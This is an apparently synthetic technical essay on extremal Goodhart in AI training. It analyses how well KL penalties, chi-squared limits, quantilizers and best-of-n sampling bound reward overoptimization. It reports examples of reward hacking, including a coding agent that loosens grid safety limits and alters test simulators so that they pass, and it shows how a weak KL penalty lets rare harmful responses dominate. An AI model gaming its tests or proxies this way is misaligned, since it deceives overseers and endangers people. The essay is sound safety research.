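# Distance from the validated distribution as a limit on extremal Goodhart losses

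## The claim and the terms it needs

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimizes the measure. The economist Charles Goodhart stated a version of it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it the wording most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Extremal Goodhart is the variety that occurs when optimization moves a system into conditions unlike those in which people checked the measure.

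AI developers run into the extremal Goodhart problem whenever they train a system against a score. A common precaution is to keep the trained system close to an earlier version whose behaviour they already know. Researchers disagree about whether this closeness limits the harm. Theorems support both sides, but many are compatible because they use different measures of closeness and different definitions of harm.

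### A chatbot and its reward model

Suppose a company builds a chatbot from a language model that has learned to imitate good answers by human writers. For any prompt, the model gives each possible response some probability. A rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation is a policy, and the starting model is the reference policy (many papers say base policy). To improve on its answers, the company pays people to compare pairs of responses and trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. The reward model's score is the proxy reward. The true reward is how good a response is by the company's actual goal, and it is not available during training.

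Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to score higher. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on training language models describes this step as maximizing the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from a limited range of responses (the validated distribution), mostly ones that the reference model would plausibly write.

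Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give an example of what can go wrong outside the validated distribution. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may reward length without limit, even though extra length stops helping past some point. They had seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. In their main experiments, a large "gold" reward model stood in for the true reward. As training pushed the proxy reward up, the gold score rose for a while and then fell. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward is still rising but the true reward is falling.

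In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define extremal Goodhart by how worlds in which the proxy takes an extreme value may differ greatly from the ordinary ones in which the proxy and the goal were observed moving together. They describe two ways this can happen. In model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplification that fits well enough where the data lie. For example, a statistician might drop the higher-order terms of a polynomial because they are tiny in the observed range, but selecting on the simplified formula then leads to the region where those terms matter. The chatbot's long answers probably belong here. In a change of regime, people learned the right relationship for the region they observed, but a different one holds elsewhere. For instance, wind speed relates to height differently above the atmospheric boundary layer than below it.

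Their other three kinds are regressional Goodhart, where selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise; causal Goodhart, where an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal; and adversarial Goodhart, where an agent with different goals causes the breakdown.

Ordinary noise makes a proxy overstate the gains from optimization, but it doesn't necessarily reverse them. Gao and colleagues show that if the true reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected true reward keeps rising with the proxy, only more slowly. Their gold scores fell, so this kind of noise can't be the whole explanation, and they expect that extremal Goodhart was mostly responsible. This is their interpretation of the curves, and they did not isolate the cause in a separate experiment.

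### Unlimited optimization of an incomplete proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled the worry mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world is a list of *L* attributes, all of which people value. A robot receives a proxy that includes only *J* of them, where *J* < *L*. More of any attribute is better, but resources are finite, so increasing one attribute can leave less for the others.

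Their illustration is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and a resource constraint keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then drops quickly. It ends up below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

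Under the general theorem, endlessly optimizing any fixed proxy of this sort drives true utility below any chosen level, regardless of the algorithm, if two conditions hold. The first is that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is compact, for every *u*.) The second is that some attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough to bring utility below that level. An attribute with a high minimum value cannot reduce utility very much. The loss occurs because, once resources run out, the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another, and reducing an attribute that the proxy leaves out does not lower the proxy's value.

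The discussion so far concerns the late stages of an unlimited process, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved a result about its beginning. If the proxy covers the attributes that people care about most at the margin, and the robot is efficient, meaning roughly that it never reduces an unmentioned attribute except to gain on the proxy, then there is a neighbourhood of the starting state in which every gain on the proxy is also a gain in true utility. The result requires efficiency because an inefficient robot could destroy a huge amount of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, and the best worst-case plan would then be to switch it off at once. So even here, staying close to the starting state helps only in combination with an assumption about how the robot moves away from it. The distance in this theorem is also between states of the world, whereas a language-model developer controls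 a distance between policies.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any misspecification, however small, leaves room for a catastrophic proxy. The proof constructs a rather unnatural proxy, and the paper predicts that the most natural ones will be fine if they meet a strong enough condition. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about any particular reward model, but it shows that a good match on the checked cases cannot by itself rule out a disaster elsewhere.

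### The reply and its five premises

The obvious way to limit extremal Goodhart losses is to stop optimizing before outputs get too far from the validated distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, offers the intuition that typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, while optimizing too hard produces atypical ones. We need five premises to turn that intuition into an argument that limiting distance limits loss.

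1. The proxy holds on the reference distribution: among the things that the reference policy does, a higher proxy reward goes with a higher true reward.
2. Optimization moves the policy only a limited distance from the reference.
3. A limited distance means a limited loss.
4. The distance is a distance over the things that cause harm. For a chatbot that may be the text of its responses. For an agent that acts over many steps, it includes the situations that its actions bring about.
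5. The reference policy itself does little harm.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, defend a version of this argument in detail. They define the match between proxy and goal as a positive correlation between proxy reward and true reward under the base policy, and derive a lower bound on how much a new policy improves the true reward. The bound falls as the new policy moves away from the base policy, but while it is above zero, the new policy must be better. This guarantee holds when distance is measured by chi-squared divergence, rather than the more common KL divergence, between the policies' occupancy measures (how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there). They show that closeness in action probabilities alone gives no such guarantee in general.

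Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) provide looser support in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes ends in catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information. They then add a KL penalty that keeps the agent near a harmless, uninformed policy. For some penalty strength and some proxy, the penalized agent does better than the uninformed policy, a result they call Goldilocks' law. This is an existence proof, so it does not identify which strength a developer should use. Marklund and colleagues list regularization toward a base policy and early stopping as practical versions of the idea, and they accept that both limit how much good the system can do.

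The critics dispute different premises. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) disputes that a small KL divergence ensures a good result. It proves that if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model, but no more true reward than the base model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) questions the choice of reference policy, from which divergence is measured. A developer who trusts a person's behaviour usually has only a model that predicts it, and the paper argues that keeping an advanced agent close to a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy does not reliably control the agent. It supports this with a theoretical result and a language-model experiment, but grants that the systems available at the time were too weak to show the failure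 exactly.

The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggests that the KL term works mostly sentence by sentence. It would suppress gibberish but do little to restrain a model's long-term plans, so a model could write fluent paragraphs that end in blatant reward hacking (scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose). The post presents this as an intuition and does not test it.

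Whether the policy moves only a limited distance depends partly on engineering. A KL budget guarantees this by setting a maximum distance. A KL penalty grows with distance but doesn't guarantee a limit, because a large enough gain in proxy reward can outweigh it. People often use the same name for both in informal discussion.

### Three distances and a one-in-a-million action

Let $\pi$ be the new policy, $\pi_0$ the reference policy and $x$ an outcome, here one complete response to a prompt. The probability ratio is the number of times likelier the response has become:

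$$w(x) = \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the responses that the new policy gives. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Chi-squared divergence is the average of the ratio itself, minus one:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} \;-\; 1$$

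Both divergences are zero when the policies are identical.

Now suppose the reference policy takes some harmful action with probability one in a million. For the chatbot, this could be a response that walks a user through something lethal. How common could the action become under each kind of limit? The worst case is a policy that uses its entire distance on this one action and shrinks the probability of everything else in proportion. If the harmful action goes from probability $p$ to probability $q$, such a policy has

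$$\chi^2 = \frac{(q-p)^2}{p(1-p)}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

A ratio cap of 100 limits the probability of the harmful action to 0.01%. A chi-squared divergence of 1 allows about 0.1%, and a KL divergence of 1 nat over the whole response allows about 9.5%. The table gives all three distances for the policy at each limit and for one that always takes the harmful action.

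| Probability of the harmful action | Probability ratio | Chi-squared divergence | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.0098 | 0.00036 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.0059 |
| 9.5% | 95,000 | about 9,000 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 13.8 |

The gap comes from the logarithm. At 9.5%, the harmful action is 95,000 times as likely as before. KL divergence multiplies the logarithm of that ratio, about 11.5, by 9.5%, which gives a little over 1 nat. Chi-squared divergence multiplies the ratio itself by 9.5%, which gives about 9,000. As Laidlaw and colleagues point out, the KL penalty grows linearly in the log-ratio, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially.

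KL divergence does limit rare actions. A KL budget of 0.0059 nats gives the same 0.1% ceiling as a chi-squared divergence of 1, but that budget is tiny by the standards of actual training. Gao and colleagues took one experiment to about 10 nats, and a budget of that size would in principle permit the harmful action about 76% of the time, although the method they used in that experiment, best-of-n sampling, has a tighter limit of its own. They warn that extremely small but well-aimed changes could substantially alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget. They also note that a policy can drift a long way in KL divergence without changing either reward.

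These figures apply to a whole response. If the budget applies to each step instead, the total can grow with the number of steps. An agent allowed 1 nat per step may be up to 1,000 nats from its reference after a thousand steps.

### Three meanings of loss

People who argue about whether distance limits "loss" may mean any of three outcomes. The mildest is no gain over the reference, as when the company spends money on training and gets a chatbot no better than the one it had. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although their definition requires only that the true reward end up where it would have been without optimization.

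A worse outcome is a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues call this reward hacking when the policy was optimized against a correlated proxy, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps their definition. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow. The proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. Under the optimized policy, these cars blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic sped up, the cars on the ramps stood still, and the true reward, which depends on everyone's commuting time, fell far below that of ordinary human driving.

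Some losses are disasters, including the unbounded loss in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid, with a proxy that rewards few outages and good results in simulation tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. They formally define performance as catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold, which lies between the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective with great skill and the value of the best uninformed policy.

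*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses a similar-looking scale. Under weak Goodhart, further optimization of the proxy is useless to the goal; under strong Goodhart, it is harmful; and under infinite Goodhart, the expected value of the goal falls without limit. However, the weak and strong cases describe how further optimization affects the goal, not how the result compares with the reference. In one weak case, the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the proxy's error follows an exponential distribution. As selection on the proxy becomes stricter, the expected goal rises and then levels off. If the error is small, it levels off near 1, well above the one half expected from random choice. Similarly, a chatbot in the overoptimization stage has passed its best point but may still be better than the model it started from.

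A policy can also have a higher average true reward than the reference while being much more likely to cause a disaster. Suppose the reference gives a harmful response one time in a million, and that response lowers true reward by 50 units. Training improves each ordinary response by 0.1 units but raises the probability of the harmful response to 0.1%. The harmful responses then lower the average by about 0.05 units, so average true reward still rises by about 0.05, even though the harmful response is a thousand times more likely.

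## KL-regularized policies as reweightings of the reference

Developers usually try to keep a language model near its reference policy with a KL penalty. Training then maximizes the average proxy reward minus a constant, β, times the KL divergence from the reference. The optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy reward. This formula can be used to calculate how far a penalty lets a policy move, which is the second of the five premises, and how likely a rare harmful action becomes.

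### Deriving the formula

Let $r(x)$ be the proxy reward of response $x$ to some fixed prompt. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

The constant β is positive. It works as a price, in units of proxy reward per nat of divergence.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has the standard derivation. The probabilities must sum to one, so we add a term $\lambda(\sum_x \pi(x) - 1)$ to the objective, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(x)$ to zero gives

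$$r(x) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

and rearranging gives

$$\log \pi(x) = \log \pi_0(x) + \frac{r(x)}{\beta} + c$$

where $c$ is the same for every response. Exponentiating both sides turns $c$ into a scaling factor, which has to make the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

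A zero derivative doesn't prove that this is the maximum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, supplies the missing step by rewriting the objective for an arbitrary policy. The formula implies that $r(x) = \beta\log(\pi^*(x)/\pi_0(x)) + \beta\log Z$. If we substitute this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

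The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. The proof assumes that the proxy reward has an upper limit, which keeps $Z$ finite. (Heavy-tailed rewards can make $Z$ infinite, and then no best policy exists.)

The rewritten objective also shows that training with a KL penalty amounts to fitting a target distribution. The reference, the proxy and β fully determine that target before training starts.

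### The reference as a prior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as an application of Bayes' rule, which updates a belief by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescaling. Here the reference policy is the prior, and $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ takes the place of the probability of the evidence.

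Their derivation assumes that the reward is never positive, so that $e^{r(x)}$ can serve as the probability that response $x$ counts as "optimal". Conditioning the reference on optimality then gives $\pi^*$ with β equal to 1, and other values of β just rescale the reward. For example, if $r(x)$ is the log-probability that a response is inoffensive, $\pi^*$ is the reference conditioned on the response being inoffensive.

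Korbak and colleagues tried to explain the purpose of the KL penalty. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. On their account, the penalty turns reward maximization into an update of a prior. Training is then variational inference, a search among the available models for the one closest to the Bayesian posterior.

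On this view, training can fail because the target is wrong, meaning the reward doesn't match what people want, or because it approximates a correct target badly. Extremal Goodhart is a failure of the target. Bayes' rule doesn't discount false evidence, so a reward model's mistake about an unfamiliar response counts as much in the update as a correct score. A small β increases the effect of such mistakes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes weak penalties as treating the reward as something like absolute truth, and strong ones as producing only a modest update.

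Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

### What the reweighting can change

If the reference gives a response zero probability, so does $\pi^*$, because zero multiplied by any finite factor is still zero. This is a weak protection for language models, because the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, gives every token a positive probability unless someone masks it out (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025, *The Invisible Leash*). Every finite sequence of tokens that the generation rules permit is therefore possible. Many are too unlikely to appear in samples, but training can raise their probability until they do. A developer who draws 8,192 responses from the reference has less than a 1% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million action even once.

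Wu and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning to measure how often training produced behaviour not seen in the base model. They used tasks with checkable answers, usually with at least 1,024 attempts per question. One trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the base model had solved. Training had a larger effect on reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, success on a single attempt rose from 12% to 96%, although both models solved every question given 2,048 attempts. The experiments concern correct answers, but a harmful behaviour that already appears in 12% of responses could presumably grow in the same way if the proxy rewarded it.

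For any two responses $x$ and $y$, the constant $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi^*(y)} = \frac{\pi_0(x)}{\pi_0(y)}\; e^{(r(x)-r(y))/\beta}$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that if two responses have the same proxy reward, their relative odds stay as they were in the reference, whatever β is. So a harmful response becomes more likely relative to a harmless one only if the proxy scores it higher. But with β at 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a gap of only 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds by more than $10^{43}$.

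The formula also limits each response's probability ratio. Suppose all proxy rewards lie in a range of width $B$. Since $Z$ is an average of $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ over the reference, it can't be lower than the smallest of those values, and therefore

$$\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)} = \frac{e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z} \le e^{B/\beta}$$

By the same argument, the ratio is never below $e^{-B/\beta}$, so a finite reward can't eliminate a bad response either. With $B = 10$, the upper limit on the ratio is about 22,000 at $\beta = 1$ and about 485 million at $\beta = 0.5$. If an action has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference, the limit at $\beta = 1$ keeps its probability to at most 2.2%, while the limit at $\beta = 0.5$ allows any probability.

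In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) give essentially the same limits and argue that KL regularization is too weak to prevent overoptimization. Adding a chi-squared penalty lowers the upper limit to roughly 1 + $B$/β. Either limit needs a finite $B$, which most reward models don't have. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) calls the assumption of bounded rewards unrealistic because the last layer of a typical reward model can output any number. A developer would have to clip the scores to get a guarantee.

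### When rewarded outcomes are rare

A different bound limits the movement of the whole policy. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, study long reasoning problems in which a model earns a reward only at the end, and only if it succeeds. Let the reward lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and let $p$ be the probability that the reference earns any reward at all. They prove that

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi^*, \pi_0) \le \left(e^{R_{\max}/\beta} - 1\right)p$$

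The left side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same event. The probability of any harmful event can therefore increase by at most this amount.

For the proof, let $h(x) = e^{r(x)/\beta} - 1$, which is zero for every unrewarded outcome. Its average under the reference, $H$, is at most $(e^{R_{\max}/\beta} - 1)p$. Since $Z = 1 + H$, a short calculation shows that the total variation distance is at most $H/(1+H)$, which is no more than $H$.

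Zeng and colleagues present this as bad news, because a model that almost never succeeds will learn very little from penalized training. The same result could reassure someone worried about harm, but it holds only if every unrewarded outcome scores exactly zero. An ordinary reward model gives every response a nonzero score, so $p$ is close to 1 and the bound is usually useless. Even when $p$ is tiny, the exponential can make the bound large. If the maximum reward is 10 and $p$ is one in a million, the bound is 2.2% at β = 1. At β = 0.5 it is 485, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

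### A threshold in the penalty

We can now return to the reference policy that takes a harmful action with probability one in a million. Suppose that the proxy mistakenly scores this action 10 units above everything else, and that all other actions score the same. Under the formula, the probability of the harmful action becomes

$$q = \frac{p\,e^{10/\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{10/\beta}}, \qquad p = 10^{-6}$$

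| β | Probability of the harmful action | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 21% | 2.4 |
| 0.72 | 52% | 6.5 |
| 0.6 | 95% | 12.8 |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 13.8 |

The harmful action remains fairly rare when β is halved from 2 to 1, but it becomes almost certain when β is halved again to 0.5. If the harmful action lowers true reward by 50 units and nothing else changes, average true reward falls about 1 unit below the reference policy's at β = 1 and about 50 units below it at β = 0.5.

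The switch happens where the gain in proxy reward from the harmful action equals the KL penalty for taking it. A policy that always takes the action is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, nats from the reference, so its penalty is 13.8β. The gain is 10, so the two are equal at β = 10/13.8, or about 0.72, and the gain is larger when β is below that value.

GX-Chen and colleagues give the general rule that two responses become equally likely when β equals the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in their log-probabilities under the reference. They illustrate it with two groups of good answers, scored 0.75 and 1. Under the rule, the rarer, higher-scoring group should become the more likely one at a β of about 0.132, and in their calculations the switch happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

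The threshold falls slowly as the harmful action becomes rarer, because the KL penalty depends on the logarithm of the action's reference probability. If that probability were one in a trillion, the threshold would fall only to 0.36. The size of the proxy's error matters more. If the action instead scored 20 units too high, the threshold would double to about 1.45. To choose a safe β, a developer would need to know how badly the proxy can overrate responses too rare to appear in its checks.

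### Penalty and budget

A KL budget does not depend on the proxy's errors in this way. Mroueh explains that maximizing the proxy reward under a fixed ceiling on KL divergence gives the same exponential formula, but the developer no longer picks β, which takes whatever value makes the divergence equal to the ceiling.

The 9.5% ceiling under a budget of 1 nat for the whole response corresponds here to a β of about 0.86. If the proxy overrated the action by 1,000 units instead of 10, the action's probability under the budget would still be 9.5%, and the implied β would rise to about 86. Under a fixed penalty with β = 1, the same error would make the action practically certain.

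A ceiling of 9.5% is still far too high for an action that could kill someone. A policy can also exceed that ceiling on individual prompts, because Mroueh's budget applies to the average over prompts. For example, it could take the harmful action every time on 7% of prompts, copy the reference on the rest, and stay within an average of 1 nat.

Even when the proxy is correct, two training runs with the same β can end at very different distances from their references. Dymetman works this out for rewards that are 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. To reach 90% correct, a model that starts at 10% needs a β of about 0.23, and one that starts at 50% needs about 0.45.

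When the proxy has a limited range, the penalty implies a loose upper bound on KL divergence. If a policy does at least as well as the reference on the penalized objective, its gain in proxy reward must cover the penalty. That gain can't exceed $B$, so the policy's KL divergence is at most $B$/β, even if the policy falls well short of the optimum. In the running example at β = 1, this bound is 10 nats, but a direct calculation gives a more useful limit by showing that any such policy takes the harmful action less than 6% of the time. The optimal policy takes it 2.2% of the time, so at this β imperfect optimization makes little difference as long as the policy still does at least as well as the reference.

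### Where real training departs from the formula

Real training may not optimize the intended objective. Nobody can compute the KL divergence exactly over all possible responses, so software estimates it from samples. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) studied two common estimators, each of which can go either in the reward or directly in the loss that the network minimizes. Of the four combinations, only the plain log-ratio in the reward gave correct gradients on average. Putting the same log-ratio in the loss gave the penalty an average gradient of zero, so it did not systematically pull the policy towards the reference, whatever the value of β. The version popularized by GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, also gives biased gradients.

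Shah and colleagues then fine-tuned two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Putting the log-ratio in the loss made some runs unstable, and another biased combination made training collapse. The GRPO version trained stably, but the unbiased method produced better models on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain. The β set in a configuration file may therefore bear little relation to the β in the formula.

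GX-Chen and colleagues add that some implementations may have accidentally estimated the KL divergence in the opposite direction, averaging over the reference's responses rather than the new policy's. The best policy then has a different formula and can give probability to responses impossible under the reference.

In large systems, the policy is not quite a single distribution. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) describes training for agents in which one copy of the model generates responses and another learns from them. The first copy is often several updates behind, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same response even when their weights are identical.

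The network may also be unable to represent $\pi^*$. Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a reward for any sequence whose last token matches its first. The reference satisfies this rule about 35% of the time. The model he trained conditioned only on the previous token, so it couldn't match the last token to the first while varying the middle one. With a small β, $\pi^*$ spreads nearly all its probability over the nine rewarded sequences. At β = 0.2, the trained model instead put 97% on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them. It ended up further from the reference than its reward required. This is a toy model, but Dymetman cites earlier results that ordinary language-model architectures can't match the ideal distribution for some simple rules either.

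*ARMOR* (2026) reports a similar collapse in larger-scale continual training. Under standard penalties, the policy concentrated on a few shortcuts that the reference already contained, and its performance fell. At β = 1, the penalty acted uniformly on all deviations, including useful ones, because a KL penalty depends on distance from the reference, regardless of whether the new behaviour is good or bad.

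Many training runs stop long before they reach an optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats stopping at a chosen KL threshold as implicit regularization, and argues that explicit penalties often change little by comparison. It cites Gao and colleagues, who found that a penalty increased proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not increase true reward. It also expresses doubt that the formal result of Korbak and colleagues applies to early stopping. Early stopping is closer to training with a KL budget, since the developer measures the distance and halts, but the resulting policy need not have the exponential form.

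Early stopping can protect against the harmful action in a way the formula leaves out. Reinforcement learning from a model's own samples can directly reward only the responses the model draws. A one-in-a-million action will probably never appear in a run of 10,000 samples, however highly the proxy would score it, but it would appear about ten times in a run of ten million, even if training had not made it more likely.

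## Capping how much likelier any outcome can become

A policy under a KL limit can use all of its allowed divergence to make one rare action much more likely. To prevent this, a developer can cap the probability ratio, so that no outcome becomes more than, for example, 100 times as likely as under the reference policy. Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed as a safety measure for powerful agents, enforces such a cap. So does best-of-n sampling, a common way of improving a language model's answers.

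### Quantilizers

Taylor presented *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* at a 2016 workshop, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked.) A quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. The reference policy determines both the size of the top fraction and the odds within it:

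$$\pi_q(x) = \begin{cases} \pi_0(x)/q & \text{if } x \text{ is in the top fraction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If an action straddles the boundary, only part of its probability counts. At $q = 1$ the quantilizer samples directly from the reference, and it approaches a maximizer as $q$ approaches zero. A developer can approximate a 0.1-quantilizer by drawing many responses from the reference, ranking them, and picking one at random from the top tenth.

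MIRI gives the example of an AI system whose task is to cure cancer. One perverse way to reduce cancer rates is to increase the rate of some other terminal illness. If the reference distribution models human behaviour, this plan has almost no probability under it, so a quantilizer will rarely choose the plan, even if it scores highest on the proxy. For the same reason, a quantilizer will rarely hand its task over to a maximizer.

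The guarantee is about an unknown cost, $c(x)$, which can be any function that is never negative. No action's probability exceeds $\pi_0(x)/q$, so

$$\sum_x \pi_q(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \sum_x \frac{\pi_0(x)}{q}\,c(x) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_x \pi_0(x)\,c(x)$$

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the reference's expected loss, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. This bound holds for any proxy. For the one-in-a-million harmful action that causes a loss of 50 units, the reference's expected loss is 0.00005 units, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 0.005.

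This limits harm but doesn't promise any improvement over the reference. For that we need another assumption. Let the cost be the amount by which the proxy reward overstates the true reward, and suppose that the proxy never understates it. If the average overstatement under the reference is $k$, then

$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\ge\; \text{gain in proxy reward} - k\left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right)$$

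For example, suppose that proxy rewards under the reference are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that $k$ is 0.05. A 0.5-quantilizer's true reward is then at least 0.75 above the reference's, and a 0.1-quantilizer's is at least 1.3 above. A 0.01-quantilizer has a higher proxy reward than either, but its true reward could be 2.3 below the reference's.

### The best guarantee against an unknown cost

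Suppose a developer knows only that the reference's expected cost is at most $k$, and wants the new policy's expected cost to be at most $k/q$ whatever the cost function is. Then every probability ratio must be at most $1/q$. If some action $x^*$ had a higher ratio, the cost could be $k/\pi_0(x^*)$ at $x^*$ and zero everywhere else. The reference's expected cost would then be exactly $k$, but the new policy's would be $k$ times the ratio, which is more than $k/q$.

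A policy gets the highest average proxy reward under this cap by giving the top-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next action, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. The resulting policy is the quantilizer, so no other policy with the same guarantee scores higher on the proxy. For example, a quantilizer with a cap of $e^{B/\beta}$ scores at least as well as a KL-penalized policy whose proxy reward has a range of width $B$.

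The guarantee is most useful when hidden effects can be very bad but not very good. If their harm has a known limit, even a maximizer has a tolerable worst case, and the developer may have little reason to quantilize. If hidden effects can be very good as well as very bad, quantilizing may be dangerous. Suppose half of the reference's actions bring an unforeseen benefit of 1,000 units and the other half an unforeseen harm of 1,000. The reference averages zero, but a 0.1-quantilizer could pick only harmful actions and average −1,000. The guarantee still holds, but it only limits expected harm to 5,000, ten times the reference's 500. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

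### A sampling budget is a distance

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses independently from the reference and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The probability that it returns $x$ is at most the probability of drawing $x$ at least once, which is $1 - (1 - \pi_0(x))^n \le n\,\pi_0(x)$. Each response is therefore at most n times as likely as under the reference, and the expected cost is at most n times the reference's.

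We can also calculate the other two distances. Label each response by its percentile $u$ in the proxy ranking, from 0 to 1, and suppose that there are no ties and the percentiles form a continuum. Under the reference, $u$ is uniform. The best of n draws falls below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so its density is $n u^{n-1}$, which is also the probability ratio. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives the KL divergence:

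$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

and averaging the ratio itself gives the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2 = \int_0^1 \left(n u^{n-1}\right)^2 du - 1 = \frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}$$

Mroueh shows that both formulas are upper bounds in more realistic settings, where responses can tie or come from a finite set, although many papers treat the KL formula as exact. He writes the ranked rewards as functions of ranked exponential random variables, then uses the fact that applying the same function to two random variables can't increase the divergence between them.

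The next table shows the most that best-of-n can raise the probability of the action that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference, alongside the most that any policy could raise it at the same chi-squared or KL divergence.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence | Harmful action under best-of-n | Any policy with the same chi-squared | Any policy with the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
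| 10 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 0.001% | 0.2% | 13% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 49 | 0.01% | 0.7% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 499 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 48% |
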